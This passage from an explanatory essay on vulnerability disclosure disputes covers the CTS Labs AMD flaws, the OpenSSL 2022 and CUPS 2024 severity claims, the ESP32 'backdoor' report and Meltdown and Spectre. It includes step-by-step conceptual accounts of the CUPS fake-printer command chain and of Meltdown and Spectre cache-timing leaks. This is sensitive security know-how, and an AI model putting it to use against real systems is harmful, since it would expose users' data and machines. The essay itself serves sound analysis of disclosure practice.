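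The last column matters because CTS Labs emphasized persistence. In a clarification that TechPowerUp published, it called the persistence "extreme" and said that the only way to remove an attacker would be to unsolder chips. In AMD's assessment, only Masterkey allowed an attacker to persist. CTS Labs told TechPowerUp that it hadn't tried to make malware survive a restart in the chipset.

### The paid review

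Before going public, CTS Labs asked Trail of Bits, an established New York security firm, to check its work. Dan Guido, who ran Trail of Bits, told AnandTech that CTS Labs had been worried about whether its findings were valid. He agreed partly as a favour, expecting one bug, and asked for payment when CTS Labs sent 13. Reuters reported a fee of $16,000. Trail of Bits ran the tests on its own in about five days, using exploit code and step-by-step instructions from CTS Labs.

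Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) confirmed that the exploit code worked as described on the hardware the company tested. Every exploit required the attacker to run a program as administrator, but none required physical access to the machine. According to the summary, there was "no immediate risk" for most users, because most attackers couldn't do the work needed to build attack tools from these flaws, even with the full details. Trail of Bits considered the flaws ordinary programming mistakes of a kind researchers had already found in similar devices. It had also advised CTS Labs to disclose them through an organisation such as CERT/CC, but CTS Labs didn't do so before its announcement.

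Guido had sounded less reassuring in the first days, when he told Ars Technica that exploiting the bugs was not that complicated for someone with administrator rights. The two statements are compatible if he meant someone who already had working exploit code, which CTS Labs had given to him but not to the public. An attacker with only the white paper would have had to find the flaws again.

An independent researcher later confirmed at least one of the claims without being paid for it. In *An Arbitrary Read Exploit for Ryzenfall*, Kaplan describes how he built a working exploit for one of the flaws on his own computer, with some hints from its discoverers. He published it after AMD had fixed the flaw in a firmware update.

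The most persuasive confirmation came from AMD, which had a strong motive to deny the flaws if it could. On 20 March, eight days after first hearing of them, AMD accepted that they existed and promised fixes, in a statement reprinted in TechPowerUp's *Initial AMD Technical Assessment of CTS Labs Research* (2018). Some readers had suspected that CTS Labs had made the flaws up, but AMD's statement made that suspicion untenable.

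### Weeks or months

AMD said it would release firmware updates for the Secure Processor "in the coming weeks", with no expected loss of speed, and would work with ASMedia on Chimera. CTS Labs thought this schedule was far too optimistic. It had defended giving only one day of notice by saying that repairs might take as long as a year, so customers would still be exposed and uninformed when a normal 90-day deadline passed.

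Ilia Luk-Zilberman, the chief technology officer of CTS Labs, gave a more general defence in *Response to the amdflaws publication*. He objected that coordinated disclosure lets the vendor alone decide whether customers hear about a problem before the fix is ready. If the vendor misses the deadline, he said, many researchers publish the details, which puts customers at risk. He preferred to tell the public and the vendor on the same day what an attack could do, and to keep the method secret until the vendor had fixed the flaw. He admitted that this had a serious drawback, since nobody could check the claim, and that CTS Labs had met with disbelief as a result.

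His first complaint is fair, but customers gained little from the early warning here. They had no patch to install, and CTS Labs said that even AMD's recent BIOS option for disabling the Secure Processor left the flaws open. Customers could postpone purchases or watch their AMD machines more closely, but anyone looking for flaws now knew which parts of the chips to study.

Each side was partly right about the repairs. Six weeks after the announcement, Li On complained to SearchSecurity that no patches had appeared (*AMD patches in testing with ecosystem partners*). AMD replied that within about 30 days it had given its partners, the companies that build and sell the machines, fixes for all the flaws on EPYC servers and for Chimera on every platform. The partners were still testing them, and AMD expected to start sending out the remaining fixes that month, according to Mott in *AMD Ships Vulnerability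 Patches To Ecosystem Partners*. CTS Labs had correctly predicted that testing by motherboard and computer makers would be slow. It had also said that part of Chimera was impossible to remove from the hardware, but AMD had a way of blocking it within a month. A 90-day deadline would have given AMD time to prepare most of the fixes before the flaws became public.

Cutress had doubted the reasoning from the start, because chip designers often have undocumented ways to switch features off. He also asked whether CTS Labs would have treated Meltdown and Spectre the same way, and the finance chief answered that it would depend on the circumstances. After a few days CTS Labs stopped defending its handling of the announcement and told TechPowerUp that "there is no question we messed this one up".

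### Has an administrator already won?

The main technical objection was that an attacker needed administrator access before using the flaws. AMD said that such access "effectively grants the user unrestricted access to the system", and that an attacker who had it could do plenty of damage without these flaws. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, mocked the announcement as a warning that a computer might be insecure if someone replaced its BIOS with an evil version. Dark Reading's *AMD Processor Flaws Real, But Limited* (2018), which quotes him, said more gently that the flaws couldn't get anyone into a computer but could make an existing break-in much worse.

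The objection is mostly right for a home computer. An intruder with administrator access can already read the owner's files, record typed passwords and install malware. Controlling the Secure Processor would give the intruder little else of use.

It is weaker as a general rule, and Torvalds's joke missed part of the problem. A computer with a Secure Processor is supposed to refuse an evil version of its firmware, and Masterkey made it accept one. *CTS-Labs Response to AMD's Initial Assessment of Vulnerabilities* asked why AMD built the Secure Processor if an administrator has complete access anyway, and gave three situations in which the difference matters.

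The clearest case is cloud hosting. AMD's own security architect had said in a 2016 lecture that Secure Encrypted Virtualization was meant to protect customers' data from a rogue administrator at the hosting company. Such an administrator already has the access that the attack requires, so the requirement is no reassurance to a customer who paid for protection from exactly this person. CTS Labs conceded to Cutress that the flaws would do little to help an attacker who only rented a virtual machine on someone else's server; the danger came from whoever controlled the server.

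Stolen credentials are the second case. An office computer may hold login details left behind by the IT department, and these can give access to more valuable machines on the network. A Windows feature called Credential Guard keeps them in isolated memory that even an administrator can't read. CTS Labs said it had a version of a well-known password-stealing tool that worked despite this protection. AMD named Credential Guard among the defences an attacker would have to overcome first. Trail of Bits, however, listed bypassing it among the things the flaws could allow on a machine the attacker already controlled. CTS Labs went too far when it wrote that the flaws "turn a local problem into a network-wide problem", since intruders have other ways of spreading, but the flaws would have removed one real obstacle.

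The third is hidden persistence. A company that discovers an intruder normally wipes the affected computers and reinstalls their software. Malware in the Secure Processor would survive that, and most security products couldn't detect it, so the company might have to guess which machines to throw away. This is a worry for a bank or a government department with determined enemies. CTS Labs acknowledged this in its clarification, which sensibly described the flaws as "second-stage vulnerabilities" that mostly concerned organisations and cloud providers, a much milder description than "as bad as it gets".

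AMD's later practice also counts against its argument. In a May security bulletin, AMD (2026) listed a vulnerability in which a missing protection could let an attacker with administrator rights run code in the Secure Processor. In another notice, AMD rated a flaw in its processors' microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip, as high severity, with a score of 7.2, even though the attacker again needed administrator rights. If needing administrator access made a flaw unimportant, neither of these would have needed a fix.

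The official scores for the 2018 flaws, by contrast, were too high. INCIBE's *CVE-2018-8930* (2018), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives Masterkey 9.0, which is critical. Under version 3 of the CVSS formula, an attack that needs both local access and administrator rights can't score more than 8.2. Whoever calculated the 9.0 must have assumed an easier attack than the one CTS Labs described. They may have been following the usual practice of assuming the worst when the details are secret.

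### What real attackers did

In March 2018 the persistence argument was still mostly theoretical. Researchers had shown at conferences that malware could hide in UEFI, the replacement for BIOS, but ESET, a Slovak security company, says nobody had detected such malware in a real attack. The first detection came in August, five months after the CTS Labs announcement.

ESET's *LoJax* (2018) describes malware used by the hacking group Sednit, also known as Fancy Bear. The attackers' tools reached the firmware through a driver taken from RWEverything, a free program for reading a computer's low-level settings. The driver had a valid signature, so Windows would accept it. Loading a driver on Windows ordinarily takes administrator rights, so the attackers must already have had extensive control of a machine before they touched its firmware. Writing malware to the firmware still gave them an advantage,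 because it could survive both a reinstallation of Windows and a new hard drive. ESET found at least one computer on which they had succeeded.

LoJax shows that some attackers keep working on a machine after they become administrators, but it gives less support to the alarm over AMD. Sednit didn't need any of the 13 flaws, because it could look for machines whose firmware protections were weak or badly configured. ESET confirmed a successful installation in only one case, by a group with far more skill than an ordinary criminal. This fits Trail of Bits' judgement that most attackers wouldn't make the effort.

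Nobody seems to have documented an attack that used the AMD flaws. OpenCVE's *CVE-2018-8935* (2018), an entry for the hardware part of Chimera, shows that this flaw isn't in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, but the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) puts its chance of exploitation at 1.8%.

The lack of known attacks is weaker evidence here than for most software flaws, since the purpose of such an attack would be to hide malware where security products can't detect it. But attackers who hide the final piece of malware can still leave traces of the earlier steps. ESET found Sednit's firmware tools alongside more ordinary malware on the targets' systems. If criminals had used the AMD flaws widely, someone would probably have found their tools in the same way, though a few careful intrusions could have gone unnoticed.

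### When the finder has money at stake

Short sellers had used security research before. In 2016 the security firm MedSec found vulnerabilities in pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, then joined the hedge fund Muddy Waters in betting against the company's shares. According to Vice, this was probably the first partnership of its kind. MedSec and Muddy Waters disclosed their arrangement, unlike CTS Labs and Viceroy, if those two had one. Patients and doctors therefore knew that the people warning them would profit from their fear, but only an examination of the pacemakers could show whether they were safe.

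A short seller profits when other people are frightened into selling, whether or not they have good reason to be. Short sellers therefore have a motive to exaggerate, to choose a well-known target and to deny the company time to prepare a reply. The AMD announcement had all of these features, so the suspicion was reasonable even though nobody proved it. But a short seller does better by exaggerating the consequences of a real flaw than by making a false claim that the company could refute within days. Viceroy's report took this approach, drawing from real flaws a conclusion about AMD's finances that the share price contradicted within hours.

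Adrian Sanabria, a security researcher and former industry analyst, told Vice that he had seen little evidence of vulnerabilities moving share prices for long. Intel's shares had lost 9% in a week after Meltdown and Spectre and recovered two weeks later. If he is right, short selling based on vulnerabilities may not pay well enough to become common.

AMD also had money at stake, and its statement relied on the administrator requirement in a way that contradicted its own product design. Readers who distrusted CTS Labs because of its disclaimer had similar reason to be cautious about AMD's reply. CTS Labs had paid Trail of Bits, but Trail of Bits still published the finding that most helped AMD, that ordinary users were in no immediate danger.

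Luk-Zilberman wrote afterwards that CTS Labs should have hired five outside reviewers instead of one. More reviewers would have reduced the early disbelief about whether the exploits worked, but they wouldn't have ended the dispute over how serious the flaws were. That's because Torvalds, AMD and CTS Labs disagreed about what an administrator should be able to do, which couldn't be settled by running the exploits again.

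## Warnings that shrank on inspection: OpenSSL in 2022, CUPS in 2024 and the ESP32 chip in 2025

Testing settled most of the argument over a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software that had contained Heartbleed. In October 2022 the OpenSSL project announced that it would soon fix a critical vulnerability. A week later, after outsiders had examined the flaw on real systems, the project lowered the rating. Two later warnings shrank even faster. In 2024 a researcher said that attackers could run code on all Linux systems, but the flaws were in printing software that many of those systems don't run. In 2025 a Spanish company reported a backdoor in a common Bluetooth chip, then stopped calling it a backdoor three days later.

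### A critical fix with no details

A researcher called Polar Bear found the OpenSSL flaw while auditing the code and reported it privately on 17 October 2022, the date given in OpenSSL's question-and-answer page, *CVE-2022-3786 and CVE-2022-3602* (2022). Viktor Dukhovni found a second, related flaw the next day while studying the first. On 25 October the project confidentially alerted selected organisations. It told everyone else only that an update to OpenSSL 3.0, due on 1 November, would fix a critical vulnerability.

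Before the 2022 warning, OpenSSL had officially rated only one of its flaws critical, in September 2016, since it began rating them in 2014, according to SecurityWeek's *Anxiously Awaited OpenSSL Vulnerability's Severity Downgraded From Critical to High*. People who remembered Heartbleed had reason to worry. The Stack reported that many researchers expected something like the crisis over Log4j, a widely used logging tool whose flaw attackers had exploited on a huge scale the previous winter.

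Most security companies were not among those that got the details early, so they couldn't prepare ways to detect or block an attack. On 28 October, one security chief called the situation "pitiful" and complained that OpenSSL had in effect told attackers and defenders that the race would start on Tuesday.

The one useful fact in the announcement was the affected version, OpenSSL 3.0. It was only about a year old, and most of the world still ran older versions without the flaw. The search company Censys found 1.7 million machines on the internet that were identifiable as running OpenSSL, of which only about 7,000 ran version 3. Another firm, aDolus, checked 47 million pieces of industrial software and found no shipping product that used version 3. But Akamai, which helps run and protect websites, found that in about half the networks it examined, at least one device ran a program that depended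 on a vulnerable version. The figures are compatible because Censys counted machines visible from outside, while Akamai counted any network with even one such program inside it.

Defenders could therefore work out where they were exposed, but they couldn't tell what they were exposed to.

### What four bytes could do

The flaw was in the code that checks certificates, the digital documents that websites and people use to prove their identity. A certificate can contain email addresses. OpenSSL 3.0 had introduced code to decode punycode, a way of writing letters such as "ü" using only the basic characters that older systems understand. When this code decoded a malicious address, it could write four bytes of the attacker's choosing past the end of a buffer, a fixed-size stretch of memory.

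The buffer was on the stack, where a program keeps its working data and the address of the instruction to return to when it finishes a task. An attacker who overwrites that address may be able to redirect the program to their own instructions. OpenSSL first rated the flaw critical because overflows of this type can lead to remote code execution.

Whether this one could do so depended on what was next to the buffer. On some Linux distributions, the four bytes landed in another buffer that the program hadn't used yet. The program would later write over them, so the attack had no effect, not even a crash. Many modern systems also guard the stack, typically by having the program put a secret value in front of the return address and stop if that value has changed. An attacker would then crash the program but wouldn't control it.

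The attacker also had to reach the faulty code, which ran only after the software had checked the signatures on the certificate, according to OpenSSL's security advisory (2022). Either a certificate authority, one of the organisations that vouch for identities online, had to sign the malicious certificate, or the program had to carry on even though it couldn't trace the certificate to an authority it trusted.

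A victim's program also had to read the certificate. A browser or similar program would read it when connecting to the attacker's server, but a server would read one only if it asked its visitors for certificates, which few public websites do. Dave Kennedy of the security company TrustedSec told The Stack that the flaw mattered mainly for phishing, where an attacker lures someone to a malicious site. With Heartbleed, by contrast, a stranger could send a request to any vulnerable server and read its memory.

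The flaw that Dukhovni found looked worse in one respect, because an attacker could write any number of bytes past the end of the buffer, but every byte had to be a full stop. An attacker could use this to crash a program but not to control it, and OpenSSL never rated the flaw critical.

### How the rating came down

OpenSSL's policy reserves the "critical" rating for cases such as remote code execution that is "likely in common situations". During the week of notice, several organisations that had the details tested the flaw and told the project about the memory layouts and protections they found. On 1 November OpenSSL released the fix and lowered the rating to "high".

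OpenSSL also published its reasons, including the ones that weakened its case. It distributes source code that others compile for their own machines, so it can't know how memory is arranged on all of them, and it conceded that code execution might still be possible on some platforms. It knew of no working exploit or attacks, but still called both flaws serious and urged people to upgrade.

OpenSSL corrected itself about as well as a project can, and it hadn't given the flaws a name or a logo. Its mistake was to give outside testers the details only on the day it publicly used the word "critical", eight days after it received the report. If the testers had seen the details first, the announcement might have said "high" from the start, but more people would have had to keep the secret for longer, raising the risk of a leak. Such a leak happened two years later with a set of flaws in Linux printing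 software.

### "All GNU/Linux systems"

On 23 September 2024 Simone Margaritelli, an Italian researcher known for his hacking tool Bettercap, announced an "Unauthenticated RCE vs all GNU/Linux systems (plus others)" in an X post reproduced by Hackread (2024). RCE stands for remote code execution, and "unauthenticated" means the attacker needs no password. Margaritelli rated the severity 9.9 out of 10 and promised full details in less than two weeks. Paganini (2024), in *CUPS flaws allow remote code execution on Linux systems under certain conditions*, quotes his complaint that developers were still arguing about whether some of the issues affected security.

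The post didn't name the software. Hackread suggested OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, or Linux's built-in traffic filter, but stressed that these were guesses. A flaw like that in either would have been a disaster for the internet.

The flaws were in CUPS, the system that Linux and similar operating systems use for printing. Margaritelli had reported them on 5 September to OpenPrinting, the project that maintains the affected parts. Solar Designer (2024) wrote in *CUPS printing system vulnerabilities*, a message to a security mailing list, that the plan was to tell Linux distributors on 30 September and the public on 6 October. On 26 September someone posted Margaritelli's private report online. Margaritelli published everything at 20:00 UTC that day, after giving two hours' notice. Someone else posted another exploit within about two hours.

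### How a fake printer runs a command

Writing as evilsocket (2024), in *Attacking UNIX Systems via CUPS, Part I*, Margaritelli described how he had chained several weaknesses together:

1. The attacker sends the target one short network message containing a web address. A program called cups-browsed, which looks for printers, listens for such messages on port 631 and by default accepts them from anyone.
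2. The target connects to that address and asks the supposed printer to describe itself.
3. The attacker's server answers with a description that has extra lines hidden in it. CUPS copies the text, unchecked, into the file that tells it how to use the printer. One of the extra lines contains the attacker's command, and another tells CUPS to pass print jobs to a helper program, foomatic-rip, which will run it.
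4. The fake printer appears in the user's list without any notification. When someone prints to it, the command runs.

Step 4 relied on a weakness that developers had fixed in an earlier version of the helper program in 2011. Nobody carried the fix over when the program became part of CUPS. CUPS developers told Margaritelli that it was hard to restrict the commands because probably hundreds of printer models from before 2010 worked only through this program.

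### What the headline left out

The first condition missing from Margaritelli's post was that cups-browsed has to be running. Red Hat's *RHSB-2024-002* (2024) says that every version of the company's Linux contained the flaws but that the service was off by default. The service was running on the new Ubuntu laptop that Margaritelli attacked in his demonstration. Exposure therefore varied between distributions, and Margaritelli was wrong to write "all GNU/Linux systems".

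The attacker must also be able to reach the machine. OpenPrinting was too optimistic when it argued that attacks from the internet were improbable because internet servers don't have this software installed and a router usually shields office computers. Margaritelli had scanned the whole internet several times a day for weeks, and hundreds of thousands of devices had connected back to him, with peaks of 200,000 to 300,000 at once. Datadog Security Labs gave a lower figure, tens of thousands of systems with the port open. The connections show that the first two steps worked on those devices, but not that anyone would ever print from them.

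The most important omission from the CUPS warning was that the command runs only when someone sends a job to the fake printer. Ullrich (2024), in *Patch for Critical CUPS vulnerability*, told readers not to panic and saw little or no danger to systems that nobody prints from, which includes most servers. The attacker also gets limited control, because the command runs under "lp", a printing account that can't read users' home directories.

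The attack was more plausible inside an office. An intruder on the local network can advertise a fake printer by a second route, and Rapid7 (2024) confirmed in its own tests that blocking port 631 doesn't stop this. According to Margaritelli, an attacker can also replace the address of an installed printer. An employee who prints to the usual machine would then set off the attack. But the attacker has to get into the network first, as with Badlock.

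Ullrich wrote that an attacker might be able to trigger a print job remotely instead of waiting for one, and SecurityWeek reported that Margaritelli later said the exploit could be adapted to need no user action. Censys' *Understanding the CUPS Vulnerability* still concluded that most cases seemed to require user action.

Margaritelli knew about the main limits when he wrote his post. He had written in his private report, which leaked as *CUPS disclosure leaked online*, that an attacker's code runs as the lp user and only when someone sends a print job. He couldn't mention printing in public without telling attackers where to look. But he could have said, while revealing little, that the victim had to do something first and that the attacker wouldn't get full control of the machine.

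### The score of 9.9

A Red Hat engineer estimated the score and another reviewed it, according to a screenshot that Margaritelli published from VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating disclosure. Margaritelli said he wasn't familiar with CVSS and, judging by impact, wouldn't have given the flaw a 9.9 himself.

Readers could have told from the CUPS score of 9.9 that something was missing. Under version 3 of the CVSS formula, a flaw that requires user action can't score above 9.6, so whoever arrived at 9.9 must have assumed that the attack worked without anyone printing. OpenPrinting says the final scores were between 8.4 and 9.1.

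Other sources give much lower scores. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-47176* (2024) lists the flaw in cups-browsed at 5.3, which is medium. On its own, that flaw only makes a computer contact an address the attacker chooses, and the damage comes from the flaws exploited after it. The lower score is correct for the one flaw but would mislead an administrator who wanted to know what an attacker could do with the whole chain. CISA's assessment, recorded in GCVE's *CVE-2024-47176* the day after the release, was more informative than either score. CISA stated that a proof of concept existed, that attackers couldn't automate the attack, and that a successful attack would give them only partial control.

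### Twenty-two days of argument

Margaritelli defended himself by saying that nobody had listened when he was quiet. He wrote on the evilsocket blog that the research had taken two days and the disclosure 22, most of which he spent arguing about whether the bugs were worth considering. He described condescension and personal attacks from developers who, in his view, resented criticism of their design. He used "a pinch of drama" to make them change their priorities, and claimed that two tweets had led to more fixes than all the arguing.

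OpenPrinting called his post overhyped, but also thanked him for a detailed investigation and said free software needs people like him. According to OpenPrinting, Michael Sweet, the author of CUPS, had already prepared patches for the affected components when the leak forced an early release. The maintainer who wrote OpenPrinting's account had been away for part of September, some of it at a conference. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, applied the patches so quickly that most of Ubuntu's fixes were ready when the details came out.

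OpenPrinting doesn't say when Sweet wrote the patches, so it's hard to tell how much the post sped things up. It evidently had some effect, because the same maintainer says that a member of Canonical's security team told him about it on 24 September and that he was in continuous contact with the team from then on. Margaritelli was probably right that drama got attention that his reports hadn't. That doesn't excuse his claim about "all GNU/Linux systems", because a true statement about millions of Ubuntu desktops might have got the same attention.

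### Scans and attempted attacks

When the details came out, Rapid7 knew of no attacks. Datadog Security Labs saw internet scans for vulnerable machines within hours, and Tenable (2024) says this activity included attempts to install a malicious printer. Senki's *Using your printer ports to attack* quotes an alert from the Shadowserver Foundation, which monitors internet attacks, about a "large increase" in queries to the port.

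Many of the people scanning were researchers. *Survey of CUPS exploit attempts* (Ullrich, 2024) examined a week of traffic to a honeypot and found plenty of scanning but no evidence of exploitation. One scanner's web address included a promise to notify the owners of vulnerable machines. Ullrich pointed out that his honeypot didn't answer the messages it received, so it couldn't have recorded what an attacker would have done next.

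Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-47176* does list the cups-browsed flaw as exploited, citing the security company VulnCheck. That could refer to attempts like those Tenable describes, since installing a fake printer on someone's computer is already an unauthorised use of the flaw. But the attacker gains little until someone prints, and nobody seems to have published a case in which the attacker's command then ran on a victim's machine.

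Akamai found another way to exploit the open port, in which one message makes a vulnerable computer send web requests to a third party. By sending the message to many computers, an attacker could flood a website at very little cost, according to SecurityWeek. OpenPrinting lists this as a separate flaw, CVE-2024-47850, with the same remedy. The large number of exposed machines that had alarmed Margaritelli mattered more for this attack than for his own, because an attacker could use each of them even if nobody ever printed from it.

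### The ESP32 "backdoor"

The ESP32 is a chip that costs about €2 and provides Wi-Fi and Bluetooth in cheap connected devices. Its Chinese maker, Espressif, had sold a billion of them by 2023. On 6 March 2025 the Spanish security company Tarlogic issued a press release about the chip to accompany a conference talk. The original headline said that Tarlogic had detected a backdoor "that could infect millions of IoT devices" (Elektroda, 2025). (IoT, the internet of things, means everyday objects with a network connection.) A backdoor usually means a hidden entrance that someone left on purpose, so the headline implied that Espressif had built one into devices in a huge number of homes. The story spread through the news site BleepingComputer, Slashdot and Google News.

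Tarlogic warned in the release that attackers could impersonate trusted devices and permanently infect phones, smart locks and medical equipment. Much of the text promoted BluetoothUSB, the company's new free tool for testing Bluetooth security.

Tarlogic had found 29 commands that Espressif hadn't documented. Bluetooth software is split between a host, which handles tasks such as pairing and encryption, and a controller, which runs the radio. The host sends the controller commands in a standard format, and the standard reserves a range of them for each manufacturer's own use. Espressif's undocumented commands let a host read and change the chip's memory, or change the address by which other Bluetooth devices recognise it.

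The release left out who could send these commands. In most products, the host and the controller run as one program on the same ESP32. Writing for Espressif in *ESP32 Undocumented Bluetooth Commands*, Jain (2025) explained that an attacker would already need to be running code on the chip with full privileges, and such code can read and change the memory without the commands. An attacker can't send the commands over Bluetooth or the internet without first getting in through some other flaw.

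The warning was more justified for a less common design, in which the ESP32 serves only as the radio for another computer and carries out any command that computer sends over a cable. Tarlogic's *ESP32 hidden HCI vendor commands, technical details and use cases* explains how an intruder who controls the other computer could extract Wi-Fi passwords and Bluetooth pairing keys, bypass the chip's protection against unsigned code, and plant software that receives secret instructions by radio. On chips without the newest form of that protection, the planted software could survive a restart.

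Like the AMD flaws, the commands mainly help an attacker who has already broken in, and Espressif accepted that they pose a risk at that stage. They are a real weakness in some products, but they didn't justify a warning about millions of devices.

Researchers quickly corrected the claim. heise online's *Undocumented commands tear security hole in ESP32 Bluetooth* quotes the researcher Pascal Gujer, who wrote on X that the commands were a tool for use after a break-in and "not an 'instant game over'". Hackaday's *The ESP32 Bluetooth Backdoor That Wasn't* (2025) reported a broader objection from another researcher, Xeno Kovah. He argued that Bluetooth controllers normally include manufacturers' own commands, so if Espressif's were a security risk, millions of chips from Texas Instruments, Broadcom and others were too.

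Kovah's argument is a good reason not to call the commands a "backdoor", which implies a hidden purpose. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the risk, since a practice can be both common and careless. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, took a middle position in *Tarlogic discovers undocumented HCI commands in Espressif's ESP32 module* (2025), saying that the commands posed no security risk by themselves but were bad practice and made an attacker's work easier.

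On 9 March, three days after the release, Tarlogic added a note saying that "hidden feature" was a better term than "backdoor", but it still maintained that the commands could help attackers who tamper with devices before they reach the customer. Espressif (2025) replied the next day that the commands were for debugging and couldn't be accessed remotely, and promised to remove them anyway. In May, Espressif announced in its *Security Advisory Follow-Up* (2025) that it had disabled and documented them, though updates for two older versions of its software were still to come. Ordinary Bluetooth software on the chip didn't use these commands, so Espressif lost little by disabling them, and its promise to remove them was not an admission that Tarlogic had been right.

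### What people didn't know when the alarm peaked

All three warnings were about something real, and in each case the missing facts made it less frightening.

| | OpenSSL | CUPS | ESP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public claim | A critical flaw | Remote code execution on all Linux systems, rated 9.9 | A backdoor in millions of devices |
| Time until the main correction | 7 days | 3 days | 3 days |
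| Who corrected it | The project, after outside tests | The discoverer's own technical account, then Linux vendors and maintainers | Outside researchers, Tarlogic and Espressif |
| What the public didn't know | The type of flaw, the certificate check, the effect of memory layout | The software affected, the need for a print job, the limited account | That an attacker must already control the chip or the computer attached to it |

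During the days of greatest alarm about OpenSSL and CUPS, only a small group could check the claims. Everyone else had little more than a severity rating, and both ratings were early estimates. OpenSSL's was based on the general type of bug, before anyone had tested it widely, and the CUPS score ignored a condition in Margaritelli's own report. An early estimate does little harm in a private discussion, where people who know the details can revise it, but when it is public and the details are secret, readers tend to assume the details resemble the worst case they remember.

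Tarlogic found the commands in files that Espressif publishes for developers, so secrecy doesn't explain the ESP32 alarm. A specialist who knew how Bluetooth controllers work could see the problem with the claim almost at once, but most readers of the headline couldn't, and the correction didn't reach all of them. Espressif complained that some news reports still hadn't changed. Tarlogic amended its headline, but the line beneath it still says that the chip "has a backdoor".

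An advance notice can keep the method of attack secret and still prevent much of this if it includes which versions are affected, where the attacker has to be, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much control the attacker gets. OpenSSL gave the affected versions, which was the fact defenders used most. The other three are inputs to a CVSS base score. If Margaritelli had published those inputs along with the 9.9 score, readers would have seen "user interaction: none", and any of the engineers who had his private report could have pointed out that the attack required someone to print.

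## Spectre and Meltdown: working attacks without documented victims

Meltdown and Spectre, the processor flaws that unsettled customers two months before the AMD announcement, also had names, logos and a website. But their discoverers published research papers with enough detail for others to repeat the attacks, and nobody seriously disputed that they worked. Both attacks let a program read memory that it should not be able to access. Unlike the AMD flaws, neither requires administrator access, and the attacker only has to run an ordinary program on the same computer as the victim.

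*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) warned that computers needed a defence immediately "to prevent large-scale exploitation". *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) described a serious threat to actual systems, because billions of devices contained vulnerable processors. In response, the industry spent years on defences, some of which slowed computers down. As of August 2026, nobody seems to have publicly documented a criminal or a spy using either flaw against a real victim.

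### What the processor leaves behind

A computer keeps programs apart by controlling which parts of memory each one may read. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can read everything. If an ordinary program tries to read the kernel's memory, the processor raises an error and the operating system normally shuts the program down.

A processor may have to wait several hundred clock cycles for a single value from memory. To avoid wasting that time, it works ahead on later instructions. When the program could take either of two paths, the processor guesses which one based on the path the program took before. Working ahead on such a guess is called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, or an instruction turns out to be forbidden, the processor discards the results and the program continues as if nothing had happened.

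However, the processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache, and it doesn't remove the copies it fetched while working ahead. A program can't look inside the cache, but it can time a read, and a fast read means the data was already there. In both attacks, the value of a secret determines which location the processor loads into the cache, and the attacker uses timing to find out which location that was.

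### One byte through Meltdown

Suppose the secret is the letter T in someone's password, which the computer stores as the number 84. A Meltdown attack reads it like this:

1. The attacker's program sets aside 256 blocks of its own memory, one for each value a byte can have, and makes sure that none of them is in the cache.
2. The program tries to read the secret byte from the kernel's memory. It has no permission, but the processor fetches the byte while it is still dealing with the permission check.
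3. The processor works ahead on the attacker's next instructions, which read from the block whose number equals the secret. This loads block 84 into the cache.
4. The check fails. The processor discards the secret and raises an error, which the attacker's program has arranged to survive. Block 84 stays in the cache.
5. The program times a read from each of the 256 blocks. Block 84 is the only fast one, so the secret is 84, or T.

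The blocks start 4,096 bytes apart because processors often fetch neighbouring data too, and closer spacing could make it unclear which block the attack had accessed. Timing 256 reads takes far longer than the rest of the attack, so Lipp and colleagues leaked one bit at a time for their speed tests, which needs only one timed read.

The team read memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second, with 0.02% of the data wrong, on an Intel processor with a feature that suppresses the error in step 4, and at 123 kilobytes per second without that feature. Operating systems kept most or all of the computer's memory accessible to the kernel, so the attacker could read other programs' data as well as the kernel's own. The team recovered passwords saved in Firefox. The attack also worked between containers, which cheap hosting companies use to separate customers on a shared kernel. It failed on the AMD and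 ARM processors they tried, though they couldn't rule out that a faster version would succeed.

### One byte through Spectre

Spectre makes the victim's own software fetch the secret. Before reading from a list, programs often check that the requested position lies inside it. In simplified form, the code in Kocher and colleagues' example checks whether x is smaller than the length of list 1. If it is, the code takes the value at position x in list 1, multiplies it by 256, and uses the result as the position to read in list 2.

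The attacker first sends several valid values of x, so that the processor will predict that the check will pass. The attacker then makes sure that list 1's length isn't in the cache and sends an x far beyond the end of the list, equal to the address of the secret minus the address where list 1 begins. While the processor waits for the length, it predicts that the check will pass and reads the secret as if it were an entry in list 1. If the secret is again 84, the processor then loads position 84 × 256, or 21,504, of list 2. When the length arrives, the processor undoes its work, but that part of list 2 stays in the cache, where the attacker can find it by timing.

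The victim's program is allowed to read its own memory, so a stricter permission check wouldn't help. But the attacker has to find suitable code in the victim's software and work out how to influence it, whereas a Meltdown attacker supplies all the code. A second version of Spectre, v2, makes the processor mispredict where a program will jump next, so that the victim briefly runs a fragment of code the attacker has chosen from what is already in the victim's memory.

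Kocher and colleagues read memory at about 10 kilobytes per second with an unoptimised demonstration program. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, which could read private memory from the part of the Chrome browser it ran in. Chrome had made its clock imprecise to prevent timing attacks, so the researchers ran a second task that only counted, and used the count as a clock.

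### The search for real attacks

By early February 2018, the testing organisation AV-Test had collected almost 140 files related to the two flaws, and some reports described them as malware. Grooten (2018), in *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre*, looked some of them up and found names such as "MeltdownTest.exe". The files lacked the layers of disguise that criminals normally add to malware. AV-Test itself believed that at least most of them were proofs of concept.

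Grooten doubted that criminals would ever make much use of the flaws, and his forecast has held up. Reading memory doesn't let an attacker run code or get access to the stored files that most attackers want. He recommended installing the patches, but considered a forthcoming fix for Adobe's Flash Player more urgent because attackers were already using the flaw it repaired. He also cited Heartbleed as a memory-reading flaw that attackers had hardly used, "if it even was at all", although the Canadian tax agency had confirmed a theft through Heartbleed four years earlier.

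The closest thing to a counterexample is a working Spectre exploit that the French researcher Julien Voisin found on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for antivirus products to scan. His *Spectre exploits in the "wild"* (2021) describes how the exploit read a Linux system's file of scrambled passwords in a couple of minutes on a vulnerable machine. The exploit stopped if it detected a particular processor protection, and it seems to have relied on Linux code that developers fixed in 2018.

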